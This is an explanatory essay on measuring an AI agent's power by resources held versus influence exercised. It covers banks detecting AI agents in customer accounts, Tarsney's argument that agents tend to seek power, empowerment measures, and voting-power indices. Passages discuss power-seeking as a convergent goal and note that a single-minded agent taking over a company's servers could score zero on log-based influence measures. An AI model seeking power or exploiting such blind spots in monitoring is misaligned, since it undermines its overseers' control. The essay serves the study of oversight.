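# Measuring an AI agent's power by the resources it holds and by the influence it has exercised

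## What is the difference between holding resources and exercising influence?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs or making payments, without a person directing each step. Its power is its ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not it uses that ability. Power can't be measured directly, so it has to be estimated. One way is to count the resources the agent holds, such as money, permissions, accounts, votes or followers. Another is to record what its actions have changed in systems, people and events. The two methods can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

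*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October article in Axios, reported that large US banks were detecting third-party AI agents inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) described the same activity. Usually the customer had agreed to it and had given the agent a username and password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. A bank can check the login's permissions to see whether the agent can view a balance, buy something or move money to another account. To find out what the agent has done since it logged in, the bank can check a log of payments, transfers and calls.

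In practice both answers are murky. The permissions belong to the login, and the bank may not know that an agent is using it. As for the log, Mills's unnamed sources said that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity follows the customer's instructions, and one executive had trouble telling agents apart. Some banks had nonetheless tracked agents contacting call centers, or taking steps that looked independent of what the user had asked for. ("Looked" is the operative word. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.)

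### Stocks and flows

In economics, a stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as a bank balance, and a flow is a quantity that builds up over a period, such as income. A balance is measured in dollars and income in dollars per month, so "an income of $3,000" is incomplete without the period.

An agent's holdings are a stock, and a stock measure counts them at a stated time, such as $50,000 of spending authority or write access to twelve databases at noon on November 1. Influence exercised is the difference that the agent's actions have made over a period, and a flow measure counts or sums it, for example as four decisions changed per month. A stock measure requires only an inventory, while a flow measure requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the agent's action. For example, if a standing order would have paid a bill on Friday anyway, an agent that pays it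 on Thursday has changed very little.

The comparison with accounting is limited in one respect, because income minus spending equals the change in a balance, but no such equation links an agent's influence to its holdings. An agent can change many decisions and own exactly what it owned before, or spend its whole budget on something that makes no difference to anyone, so nobody can calculate one measure from the other.

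In an invented example, a manufacturing firm uses two AI agents. The purchasing agent may spend up to $2 million without approval but buys nothing in November. The reviewing agent has no budget, but it reads suppliers' quotes and can post messages to the procurement manager. On November 12, it posts a message pointing out that the cheapest quote leaves out a delivery charge. The manager, who was about to accept that quote, gives the $400,000 contract to another supplier.

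| | Purchasing agent | Reviewing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending authority on November 30 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Decisions changed in November | 0 | 1 |
| Contract value redirected in November | $0 | $400,000 |

The purchasing agent is far ahead in the top row, and the reviewing agent is ahead in the other rows. All the figures are correct, but they don't measure power.

### Means, ability and use

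Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, uses the example of a car's ability to slow down when the driver touches the brake pedal. Kenny calls the brake mechanism the "vehicle" of that ability, meaning the part that makes the car able to slow down. Slowing down at a particular junction is an exercise of the ability. A mechanic can remove and weigh the brakes, and a bystander can time the car as it slows, but the ability itself, Kenny writes, "has neither length nor breadth nor location".

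The same division applies to an agent with access to a customer's bank account. The login and the money in the account are its means, being able to transfer the money is an ability, and each transfer it makes is a use of that ability. Mills reports that most banks have authorized or are moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see a customer's finances but not change them. An agent switched to read-only access can still see the same account and balance, but it can no longer move the money. An inventory that lists "access to one account holding $80,000" would not show this change unless it also listed the kind of access.

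Power is an ability. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, a standard work of political theory, starts from John Locke's definition of power as being able to make or receive a change, and adds being able to resist one. On this account, someone can have power without ever using it. Lukes also takes from Kenny the point that human powers are typically two-way, meaning that someone who has all the conditions for using a power may still choose not to. The purchasing agent's situation in November looks similar. If it really could have placed $2 million of orders, it had a good deal of power that it did not use in the period observed.

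Overlooking this distinction leads to two mistakes, which Kenny calls forms of reductionism. One is to reduce powers to their exercises, as he says David Hume did by dismissing the distinction between a power and its exercise as frivolous. The other is to reduce powers to their vehicles, and Kenny's example is René Descartes, who identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Peter Morriss brought the argument into political theory in his 1987 book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, and the errors are called the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy in that field.

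Lukes finds social scientists committing both. Robert Dahl, who defined power by what one person can get another to do, and other political scientists of that school equated power with winning: they looked at who prevailed in contested decisions. That is the exercise fallacy, and it hides anyone who could have prevailed and didn't try. The vehicle fallacy is common among military analysts who equate power with troops and weapons. Lukes's counterexamples are the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, where military superiority did not amount to power. (There is a dissent. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that the vehicle fallacy is no fallacy if one measures resources relative to how others hold them.)

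In the invented example, it would be a vehicle fallacy to call the purchasing agent powerful because of the $2 million, without checking whether suppliers accept its orders or whether the finance department cancels them. Calling the same agent powerless because it bought nothing would be an exercise fallacy. Judging the reviewing agent's power by its one success would be an exercise fallacy too. The manager may heed any message it sends, or she may only have been worried about delivery charges that week and would ignore the next ten messages.

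Lukes still allows that watching power in use can give evidence of who has it, and that counting resources can be a clue to how it is distributed. Another of Kenny's distinctions, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, helps in judging how good that evidence is. Evidence is a *symptom* if people had to discover by observation what it goes with, as they did with a red sky at night and good weather the next day. It is a *criterion* if anyone who grasps the concept already sees the connection. For example, singing a carol from memory is a criterion of knowing it, though a person can know a carol for years without singing it.

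Kenny does not apply this distinction to measuring power, but it carries over fairly well. If an agent has deliberately brought about a result, that is close to a criterion of its having been able to, at least then and there. Flukes are an exception, since a novice's hole in one doesn't show that the novice can do it. A large budget is more like evidence of power, as a red sky is evidence of the coming weather. Inferring power from it requires knowing how reliably agents of this kind turn money into results (conversion). A flow measure, which tracks influence exercised, is therefore more tightly connected to power but covers only what the agent has tried, while a stock measure, which tracks resources held, extends to what it has never tried.

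### Is the ability worth talking about at all?

If people can observe only means and effects, one option is to report those and leave out the ability itself. Some social scientists have wanted to do roughly that. Lukes cites Bruno Latour, who proposed abandoning the notion of power, and James March, who called it "a disappointing concept". The underlying complaint is that abilities don't explain anything. Saying that an agent got its way because it had power is like saying, as the doctor in Molière's play does, that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power".

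That may be a fair complaint about explanation, but measurement has a different purpose. Lukes, building on Morriss, gives a practical reason for keeping the concept, which is that people need to know what others could do for them or to them in circumstances that have not come up yet. This means knowing an official's formal powers as well as what the official can really do, and might do under pressure. Lukes repeats Brian Barry's observation that a society's powerful people must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe, and a bribe pays for what someone is in a position to do in future.

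A bank deciding whether to block an agent faces the same kind of question. According to Mills, banking executives fear what agents with login access *might* do, especially where a customer has authorized them to buy things or move funds. A clean log for October doesn't show what an agent could do, and its list of permissions shows this only in part, so the bank has to infer the agent's abilities from these two records.

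### Power over people

An AI agent produces much of its effect through people, and social psychology has terms for this kind of influence. In 1959 John French and Bertram Raven defined social influence as a change in a person's belief, attitude or behavior that results from another person's action. They defined social power as the potential for such influence, meaning the ability to produce the change with the resources available. Power is therefore the ability itself, rather than the resources or the resulting change. Their definition of influence is too narrow for AI agents, because an agent that deletes a database has exercised influence even if nobody's beliefs, attitudes or behavior change.

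French and Raven also sorted social power by what it rests on. They listed five bases: being able to punish, being able to reward, holding a recognized position, being someone others identify with, and having expertise. Raven added information as a sixth in 1965. Some of these bases are much easier to count as holdings than others. Power to reward often rests on money, which is easy to count. Information is harder to count. The reviewing agent's message worked by giving the manager a missing fact about a delivery charge, and no ledger had an entry for that fact. Expertise is harder still, because people defer to someone they believe to be an expert, whether or not the belief is true. An agent's expert power therefore depends partly on what other people believe, which an audit of the agent will not show.

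### Why measure an AI agent's power?

The bank's reason is ordinary risk control. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have a more general one. They think an agent may have reason to gain power almost regardless of what it wants, because power is useful for a very wide range of final goals. They call this kind of goal a *convergent instrumental goal*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the claim precise enough to prove parts of it. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. At any point an agent has a set of available strategies, and each leads to a probability distribution over final outcomes, which Tarsney calls a lottery. On the simplest version of the definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one extra.

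Suppose a customer's bill can be paid on time, paid late or left unpaid. If an agent has read-only access, it can't change the outcome, and the bill stays unpaid. If it has authority to make payments, it can bring about any of the three outcomes, because it can pay the bill on time, pay it late or leave it unpaid by doing nothing. Payment authority therefore gives the agent more power, even if it never pays a bill.

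Now let chance pick the agent's goals, favoring no outcome over another and allowing no ties. One time in three the agent's favorite outcome is "unpaid", and it has no preference between the two kinds of access. The other two times it wants payment authority. If it tosses a coin when it has no preference, it chooses payment authority with probability

2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6.

Tarsney proves that, in general, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with strictly more options, but is not certain to. The choice is certain only if the better position widens the agent's options in every direction. If a forgetful customer handles the bill in the example, read-only access leaves some chance of each outcome. Every agent that cares about the result then does better with payment authority, because it can make its favorite outcome certain. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose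 resources such as money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's options in roughly this way, but concedes that this involves a good deal of idealization.

Tarsney discusses two skeptics, Gallow and Thorstad, who find that the existing arguments do not establish a general tendency to seek power. Gallow adds that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney grants that the proofs of these theorems are elementary but thinks they have consequences. For instance, an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to widen its options in every direction. That seems right, and it is a reason to watch whether an agent's power is growing, though it does not show that any existing agent is trying to gain power.

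People who want to limit an agent's power must also choose between measuring its resources and measuring its influence, and the limits now used in finance mostly apply to resources. Read-only access is one. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes another, from the brokerage firm Robinhood, whose accounts for AI agents keep the agent's money separate, let the customer set hard spending limits and include a button that shuts the agent off. A spending limit is easy to state and enforce because software can check it before each payment. A limit on influence would be much harder to enforce, since the effects of an action may not be known until well after it. But a spending limit like Robinhood's would restrict only the purchasing agent, because the reviewing agent works through messages.

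Tarsney's simple definition does not rank these two agents by power, because neither agent's options include all of the other's. Only the purchasing agent can place orders, but the reviewing agent can perhaps talk the manager out of a contract, which the purchasing agent's $2 million cannot buy. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that works as a convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of positions an agent might face. Ranking the two agents requires first deciding which outcomes matter, orders placed or contracts redirected, which cannot be determined from the budget or the message log.

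## How much of an agent's possible influence does its behaviour reveal?

Tarsney's definition of power by options leaves many pairs of agents unranked, including the purchasing agent and the reviewing agent. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, instead measures every agent's influence numerically. It treats the agent's actions as a message and the later state of the world as the signal received. If someone who sees only the later state can infer a lot about the agent's actions, those actions made a large difference. One number measures the influence of the agent's behavior so far, and another, in the same unit, measures the most influence that any behavior could have had from the same position.

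### Bits and mutual information

The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely results takes three such questions, or 3 bits. In general, the uncertainty about a result S, called its *entropy*, is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of each result s. Entropy is highest when all the results are equally likely, and it is zero when one of them is certain. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing the action A reduces the uncertainty about S:

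I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action.

Suppose an agent can pull one of eight levers, and each lever lights a different lamp. The lever determines which lamp comes on, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the lamp. That is 3 bits for an agent that picks uniformly at random from all eight levers, and 1 bit for an agent that divides its pulls evenly between two. For an agent that always pulls the same lever, it is 0 bits, because the same lamp comes on every time.

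All three agents have the same eight levers. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure that depends on the levers and not on the agent's habits. They called it *empowerment*:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

p(a) stands for the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the maximum is taken over every possible set of these probabilities. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when chance plays no part, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. With eight lamps that is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whichever lever the agent prefers.

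Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of an agent that can step to any neighboring square of an endless grid or stay put. In five moves it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. If there is a box nearby that the agent can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can also leave the box in different places. The gain disappears if the agent's sensors don't register the box, since the original definition counts only influence that the agent itself can perceive. That restriction doesn't suit a bank, which cares about an emptied account whether or not the agent learns of it. Some later versions drop the restriction and measure the effect on the state of the world.

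### Potential and effective empowerment

Researchers have used "empowerment" both for the maximum information an agent's behaviour could carry and for the information it actually carries. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the first *potential* empowerment and the second *effective* empowerment. It traces the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy, who in 2011 called the second quantity "actualized".

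Their formulas use skills in place of single actions. A skill Z is a label that the agent picks at the start and that fixes how it will react to whatever it meets, such as "take the north trail". S₊ is the state of the world at a random later moment, with near moments likelier than distant ones. For an agent that starts in state s₀ and behaves according to a policy π, picking its skills with equal chance,

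effective empowerment = I^π(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀),

potential empowerment = max over π of I^π(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀).

The right-hand sides differ only in the "max". Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that seeks potential empowerment takes the robot to the summit and keeps it there, because it can reach many places from there. A policy that maximizes effective empowerment sends the robot down by a different route for each skill. The robot that stays on the summit has the greatest potential influence on the hill, but the influence measured from a log of its movements is 0 bits.

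Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, because potential empowerment is the maximum over all the ways the agent could behave, including the way it actually does. In the lever example, the two are equal only if the agent pulls all eight levers equally often. An agent with a purpose has no reason to do that, so its effective empowerment will usually be below the maximum even if it isn't deliberately limiting its influence.

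However, the inequality holds only for information that flows from the actions to the world. If an agent reads the weather forecast and reminds its user to take an umbrella, the reminders in its log will predict rain, but the agent has no influence over the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore define empowerment in terms of interventions, in which an experimenter sets the action and observes what follows. With recorded data, the experimenter has to rule out common causes and any influence of the result on the action.

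When an agent reacts to what it sees over many steps, researchers use *directed information*. It counts, at each step, only what the agent's actions add to what earlier states already predicted:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

If the recorded state includes the forecast, the umbrella reminders add nothing to the measured influence. The same correction affects the agent that shows 1 bit with two levers. If it alternates strictly between them, the next lamp can be predicted from the last one, so directed information is zero from the second pull on. The agent has to choose unpredictably to show 1 bit at every pull.

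### What a log can establish

An agent's log therefore gives a lower bound on its potential influence. If its actions have carried 1 bit, it could have carried at least 1 bit. Ji and colleagues similarly call a set of learned skills a probe of potential empowerment.

An upper bound on an agent's possible influence is harder to get than a lower bound, and the number of bits in the agent's log is a bad guide to whether the log is enough to set an upper bound. The following four agents each pull a lever 1,000 times.

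| Pulls | Information per pull | Different results in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lever 1 every time | 0 bits | 1 |
| Levers 1 and 2, at random, 500 each | 1 bit | 2 |
| Lever 1 on 993 pulls, every other lever once | 0.08 bits | 8 |
| All eight levers, at random, 125 each | 3 bits | 8 |

The agent in the third row shows very little influence, but its log is enough to work out that the maximum is 3 bits, provided that each lever always does the same thing. The agent in the second row shows far more influence, but its log has no information about the other six levers, which might all do nothing or might include one that opens the front door.

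Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, estimate the maximum from such a log. They record what state the agent was in, what it did and what state followed, and fit a statistical model that predicts the result of each action. A standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, then finds the action probabilities that maximise the information the results carry about the actions. It starts by giving every action the same probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of actions whose results stand out from the average and lowers the rest, until the information stops growing.

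The method takes a lot of computation over long periods, because the number of action sequences multiplies with every step and the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. Ten pulls, each on any one of eight levers, already make more than a billion sequences. The fitted model also contains no information about kinds of action that nobody has tried. Someone has to learn about those by testing the agent's tools directly or reading how they work.

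Estimating the realized quantity from an AI agent's log is more practical. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) train a neural network on text records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw later. The network scores how well the agent's situation and action together predict a later observation, and how well the situation alone predicts it. The average difference between the two scores estimates the effective empowerment. The network also has to recognize when two differently worded descriptions refer to the same situation, since a simple count would treat them as different states.

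Song and colleagues checked the method on 800 games played by two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The games were small grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between rods. Both are simple enough to compute the exact values, and the estimates ranked states similarly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. The team also made the games harder by increasing the number of boxes on a small grid from four to seven and the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to five. Effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, and the agents' scores also fell.

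Those agents were trying to win, so the widening gap seems to reflect a lack of skill. The robot on the summit also has a gap, even though it could walk down at any time. The difference between potential and effective empowerment therefore combines abilities the agent did not use with things its position allowed but it lacked the skill to do, so it does not measure unused power alone. Unused ability is a familiar problem in the study of politics.

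### A steady cause scores zero

The agent that always pulls lever 1 lights the lamp, which would stay dark if the agent stopped. But the mutual information between its behaviour and the result is 0 bits, because mutual information measures how far results vary with the agent's behaviour, and this agent's behaviour doesn't vary. To credit the agent with the light, we need a baseline, such as what happens when nobody pulls anything.

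Biologists have run into the same difficulty. Weber (2016), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, discusses an attempt by Griffiths and colleagues to measure, in bits, how finely different causes control which protein a cell makes. One of their cases is a fruit fly gene whose RNA copy the cell can cut and rejoin in 38,016 ways, each leading to a different protein. The cutting and rejoining scored log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. The DNA scored 0 bits, even though it affects the protein, because the comparison covered neurons in a single fly's brain, which all have the same DNA.

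Weber's remedy is to count variation that could occur as well as variation that did. Possible changes count only if they could arise naturally with some real probability and would leave the rest of the organism working normally. Counting every physically possible change would include absurd cases, such as cell machinery that changes its own code after every step.

Anyone who computes an AI agent's empowerment has to make a similar choice about which actions to count as possible. They could include every string of text the agent could send, or only the kinds of message it might plausibly write in its job. Including every string gives a higher figure, but much of it may come from actions the agent would never take.

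Steady behaviour scores zero on directed information, and this matters most for single-minded agents. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an agent generates no directed information if it pursues one fixed goal and chooses its actions without any randomness. Such an agent would score zero even while taking over a company's servers one after another, because anyone who knew its goal and method could have predicted each step from the last.

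Scores rise above zero when the goal varies. Song and colleagues gave their game-playing agents randomly chosen targets, so the agents behaved differently from game to game. An evaluator who wants an agent's behavior to reveal its influence would also have to give it many different goals. A log from an ordinary deployment, in which the agent does one job, may contain very little of that variation.

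### Counting options fails too

Information about past behaviour misses much of an agent's possible influence, but counting the agent's available actions doesn't measure that influence either. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same result and one leads to a different result. Counting the actions gives 100 options, or 6.6 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because the agent can choose between only two results.

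An agent that picks evenly among the 100 actions shows only about 0.08 bits of influence, since it almost always gets the common result. Jung and colleagues conclude that a position is better measured by its capacity, the most influence an agent there could have under any way of choosing its actions. Another of their examples supports this. An agent has two actions with different results, but most longer sequences of actions end in a permanent trap. If it picks evenly among the 32 possible five-step sequences, it shows about 0.2 bits. The capacity is still 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two distinct outcomes.

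The maximum overstates an agent's power when the agent doesn't know which action is the special one. Suppose that instead of 100 actions, the agent has 100 million eight-digit codes to choose from, and only one opens a safe. The capacity is again 1 bit, because the safe can end up either open or shut. An agent that has no idea of the code gets the same score as one that has it written down. For the agent that doesn't know the code, the tiny figure for random guessing describes its power better.

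Salge and colleagues' formalism can handle this case if the measurer states what the agent knows. To someone who knows the right code, one action stands out from the others. To the agent, every code has the same one-in-100-million chance of being right, so all the actions look alike and the capacity is zero. Salge and colleagues show that averaging over what the agent can't tell apart never raises empowerment, so the figure for an agent with full knowledge is an upper limit. A password file can therefore increase an agent's power even if its account gains no new permissions.

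### Influence over what?

Counting bits also doesn't measure how much the results matter. An agent that can set a greenhouse thermostat to any of 1,024 values within a tenth of a degree has 10 bits of empowerment if the sensors can tell the values apart, while an agent that can open or close the gates of a dam has 1 bit. Using information theory to rank the purchasing agent and the reviewing agent therefore means ignoring which outcomes count, the question that Tarsney's definition left open.

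Ji and colleagues prove that the thermostat is not an isolated case. In environments with continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while the reachable results lie arbitrarily close together, so that any smoothly varying reward is nearly the same for all of them. In environments with a finite number of states, higher empowerment does guarantee a higher minimum for how well an agent can do, on average, by choosing its best skill once it learns the reward, provided that rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere. A position with less empowerment can still be better, because the guarantee is only a minimum. The guarantee also fails if rewards fall mostly on outcomes that the agent doesn't control.

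Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put goals into the mathematics explicitly. Their subject is the power left to humans: a robot assists a person whose goal it doesn't know, and they ask how much the robot's conduct leaves that person able to do. The proofs make no use of the fact that one party is human, so the same inequalities hold for any agent, including an AI agent, as long as its goal affects the world only through its own actions. (An assignment that a manager also emails to the whole office would break that condition.)

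Let G be the agent's goal, drawn with equal chance from N candidates, and let ξ be the sequence of states that follows over a fixed number of steps. Their main result is a chain of four quantities:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E.

Empowerment, on the right, is the most information that any behavior could carry. The term next to it is the directed information that the agent's actual behavior carries, which can't be larger because empowerment is the maximum over all possible behaviors, including this one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call I(G; ξ) *goal revelation*, the amount that an observer of the results learns about which goal the agent was pursuing. The goal affects the world only through the agent's actions, so goal revelation can't exceed the directed information. Any difference between these two comes from randomness in the agent's actions that its goal doesn't explain.

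B is a lower bound on the agent's influence, calculated from how often it succeeds. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and the agent reaches whichever one it pursues 90% of the time. An observer who guesses the goal from the outcome will be wrong at most 10% of the time. By Fano's inequality, an observer with that error rate has at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty left about the goal. The observer started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the outcome must have revealed at least 0.531 bits. An agent that succeeds this reliably must therefore have at least 0.531 bits of influence.

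None of these inequalities holds in reverse, as two constructed cases show. In one, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps in which to do it. The robot can lock the doors and leave the person a board of seven switches that have no effect on any of the four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot instead freezes the board and unlocks the doors, there are only 13 possible histories (the person enters one of the four rooms at step one, two or three, or enters none), or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors and leave the board working, even though this makes every goal impossible to reach and unlocking the doors would make success certain. The difference in empowerment grows without limit as switches or steps are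 added.

The other case keeps the two goals and the 90% rate but swaps the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still learn 0.9 bits about what the person wanted from the results, but the person never achieves the goal they pursue. An agent's aims and the outcomes can therefore share a lot of information even when the agent always fails, so evidence that an agent gets its way has to include what it was trying to do.

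Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for goal revelation that an auditor could compute from ordinary records. The auditor needs the share of attempts in which the agent reached its assigned goal, and the average number of candidate goals that an attempt satisfied, intended or not. If four goals are assigned equally often and each attempt satisfies one goal on average, chance alone would produce a 25% success rate. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the formula converts the difference between 90% and 25% into at least 1.37 bits of goal revelation. By the chain, the agent's empowerment is also at least 1.37 bits. The auditor can calculate this without modelling the environment, but the result depends on which candidate goals are included.

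### How large is the gap in practice?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran simulations to compare the quantities in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state offered eight actions and five possible outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities linking the actions to the outcomes. Each outcome was also a possible goal. In each episode, the simulated person took a single action, the one most likely to produce the goal.

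The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average goal revelation was 0.497 bits. The simulated person never acted at random, so goal revelation equalled the directed information, and behavior carried 85% of the possible influence. The minimum from success, B, averaged 0.274 bits. Knowing the goal completely would have provided 2.32 bits. Most of the information that the results did not reveal was lost to chance in the outcomes, and only 0.138 bits was lost because two goals required the same action.

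Rankings agreed less well. Within an environment, empowerment and goal revelation put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.751, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between goal revelation and B was 0.619. The same state ranked highest of the 50 under both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and under both goal revelation and B in 41.8%.

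Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which seems too harsh, since two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The state with the highest goal revelation was also, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. But the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

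The 85% figure is probably far too high for an AI agent at work. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their simulations leave out both kinds of failure, since every outcome is a goal and nothing is miswired. The episodes also last for only one action. Empowerment can keep growing with every further step, but an agent that has N possible goals and pursues them without randomness never uses more than log₂ N bits, however long it works. With the seven switches, 100 steps would give 300 bits of empowerment, of which an agent with four possible goals would use at most 2.

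## What does a count of holdings show, and when does it mislead?

An auditor can list the money, permissions and accounts an agent holds at a given time, even before the agent has taken any action, and a second auditor who follows the same rules should get the same list. Unlike a log of the agent's actions, the list includes resources the agent has never used, such as the $2 million that the purchasing agent left unspent in November.

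Counting early also leaves time to act. If a new agent turns out to have write access to a payroll database that it doesn't need, the firm can remove the access before anyone's pay changes. (This works only for holdings the auditor can find, and an agent or its owner may hide some.)

The rules for counting holdings are hard to settle, and changing them can change the total a great deal. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a guide to how governments assess one another's power, gives the example of Nigeria. In 2014 a routine statistical revision raised the country's GDP by 89% overnight. GDP measures what a country produces in a year, not what it holds, but analysts use it as a stand-in for the resources the country can draw on. Kitchen writes that nobody serious would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, but a number of formulas for national power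 would give that result. The count of an AI agent's permissions could jump in the same way if an auditor started counting access to each folder instead of each drive.

### When extra options can't hurt

People count holdings because they expect an agent with more means to be better placed. One version of this idea is a theorem, though a weak one. Let A be the set of options an agent has, and let u(a) be how good option a is by the agent's own goals (on average, if the result is uncertain). The best the agent can get is

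V(A) = max over a in A of u(a).

When an agent gains options, its set A grows into a larger set B. B still contains the best option in A, so V(B) ≥ V(A). For example, if an agent has two options, worth 3 and 5, its best attainable value is 5. A third option worth 4 leaves that at 5, and one worth 9 raises it to 9. No new option can lower the best attainable value, because the agent can ignore it.

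The proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing to keep the added option. If keeping the option worth 4 uses up 1 unit of value, the agent's best result falls from 5 to 4. The proof also assumes that the old options stay as good as they were, which often isn't true when other people can see what the agent holds. An agent with read-only access to a bank account may do its job well until it also gets authority to make transfers and the bank notices and blocks it. The agent's goals must also stay the same for the proof to hold. Finally, the theorem is about the best *attainable* value, which the agent may not reach. An agent choosing among 10,000 tools may well choose worse than it would from ten.

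Even when all these conditions hold, the improvement can be zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, similarly says that extra resources or freedom of action could become useful to an AI system as a means to its objective, but that this depends on the system and its constraints. So growth in an agent's holdings is poor evidence of how much its power has grown.

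### Luxembourg's vote

Even a formal vote can give its holder no power. Six countries founded the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, in 1957. From 1958 to 1972, its Council of Ministers made most decisions by weighted vote. Mayer (2018) explains in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* that a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed at least 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

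| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Groups of other countries (out of 32) in which its vote is decisive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 4 | 23.5% | 10 |
| France | 4 | 23.5% | 10 |
| Italy | 4 | 23.5% | 10 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 11.8% | 6 |
| Belgium | 2 | 11.8% | 6 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 |

A country's vote is decisive if a proposal passes with it and fails without it. Luxembourg had one vote, so it could be decisive only if the other supporters had exactly 11. But the other countries had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, and even numbers can't add up to 11. Under this rule, Luxembourg's vote could not have changed any result in 15 years.

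The last column of the table is the basis of the *Banzhaf index*, which John Banzhaf published in 1965 and Lionel Penrose had anticipated in 1946. For a voter i, the index is the share of all possible groups S of the other voters that lose without i and win with i:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of voters, v is 1 for a winning group and 0 for a losing one, and the sum runs over every group S. Each country in the Council faces five others, who can form 2⁵ = 32 groups. Belgium is decisive when the others have 10 or 11 votes. That requires two of the three large countries (three ways to choose them) plus the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg, which makes six groups. Belgium's index is therefore 6/32, or 0.19. Luxembourg's is 0/32.

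The index treats all 32 groups as equally likely, which is not how ministers behave. A more realistic assumption would change the figures for Belgium and Germany but not for Luxembourg, because Luxembourg's vote doesn't change the outcome in any group.

Luxembourg had half of Belgium's power by share of votes but none by the index, and textbooks often end the example there. Mayer objects that Luxembourg's vote was worthless only under this particular rule. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965. And when the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, a decision needed both 12 votes and the support of four countries. Germany, France and Italy together had the 12 votes, so Luxembourg could be the fourth country they needed. Luxembourg was decisive only in that group, which raises its index to 1/32, or about 0.03.

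Luxembourg also had close neighbors. It had formed a customs union with Belgium and the Netherlands in the 1940s, and Mayer calculates what happens if the three agree on a position by majority and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg decides the bloc's position when the other two disagree, which is half the time. The bloc is decisive when exactly two of the three large countries are in favor, which is true of three of their eight possible combinations. Luxembourg's index is then

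1/2 × 3/8 = 0.1875,

the same as Belgium's and the Netherlands'. Those two had 6/32 before, which is also 0.1875, so by this measure letting Luxembourg in cost them nothing. Its one vote is worth 0, 0.03 or 0.19, depending on the rule and on whether the three neighbors vote together.

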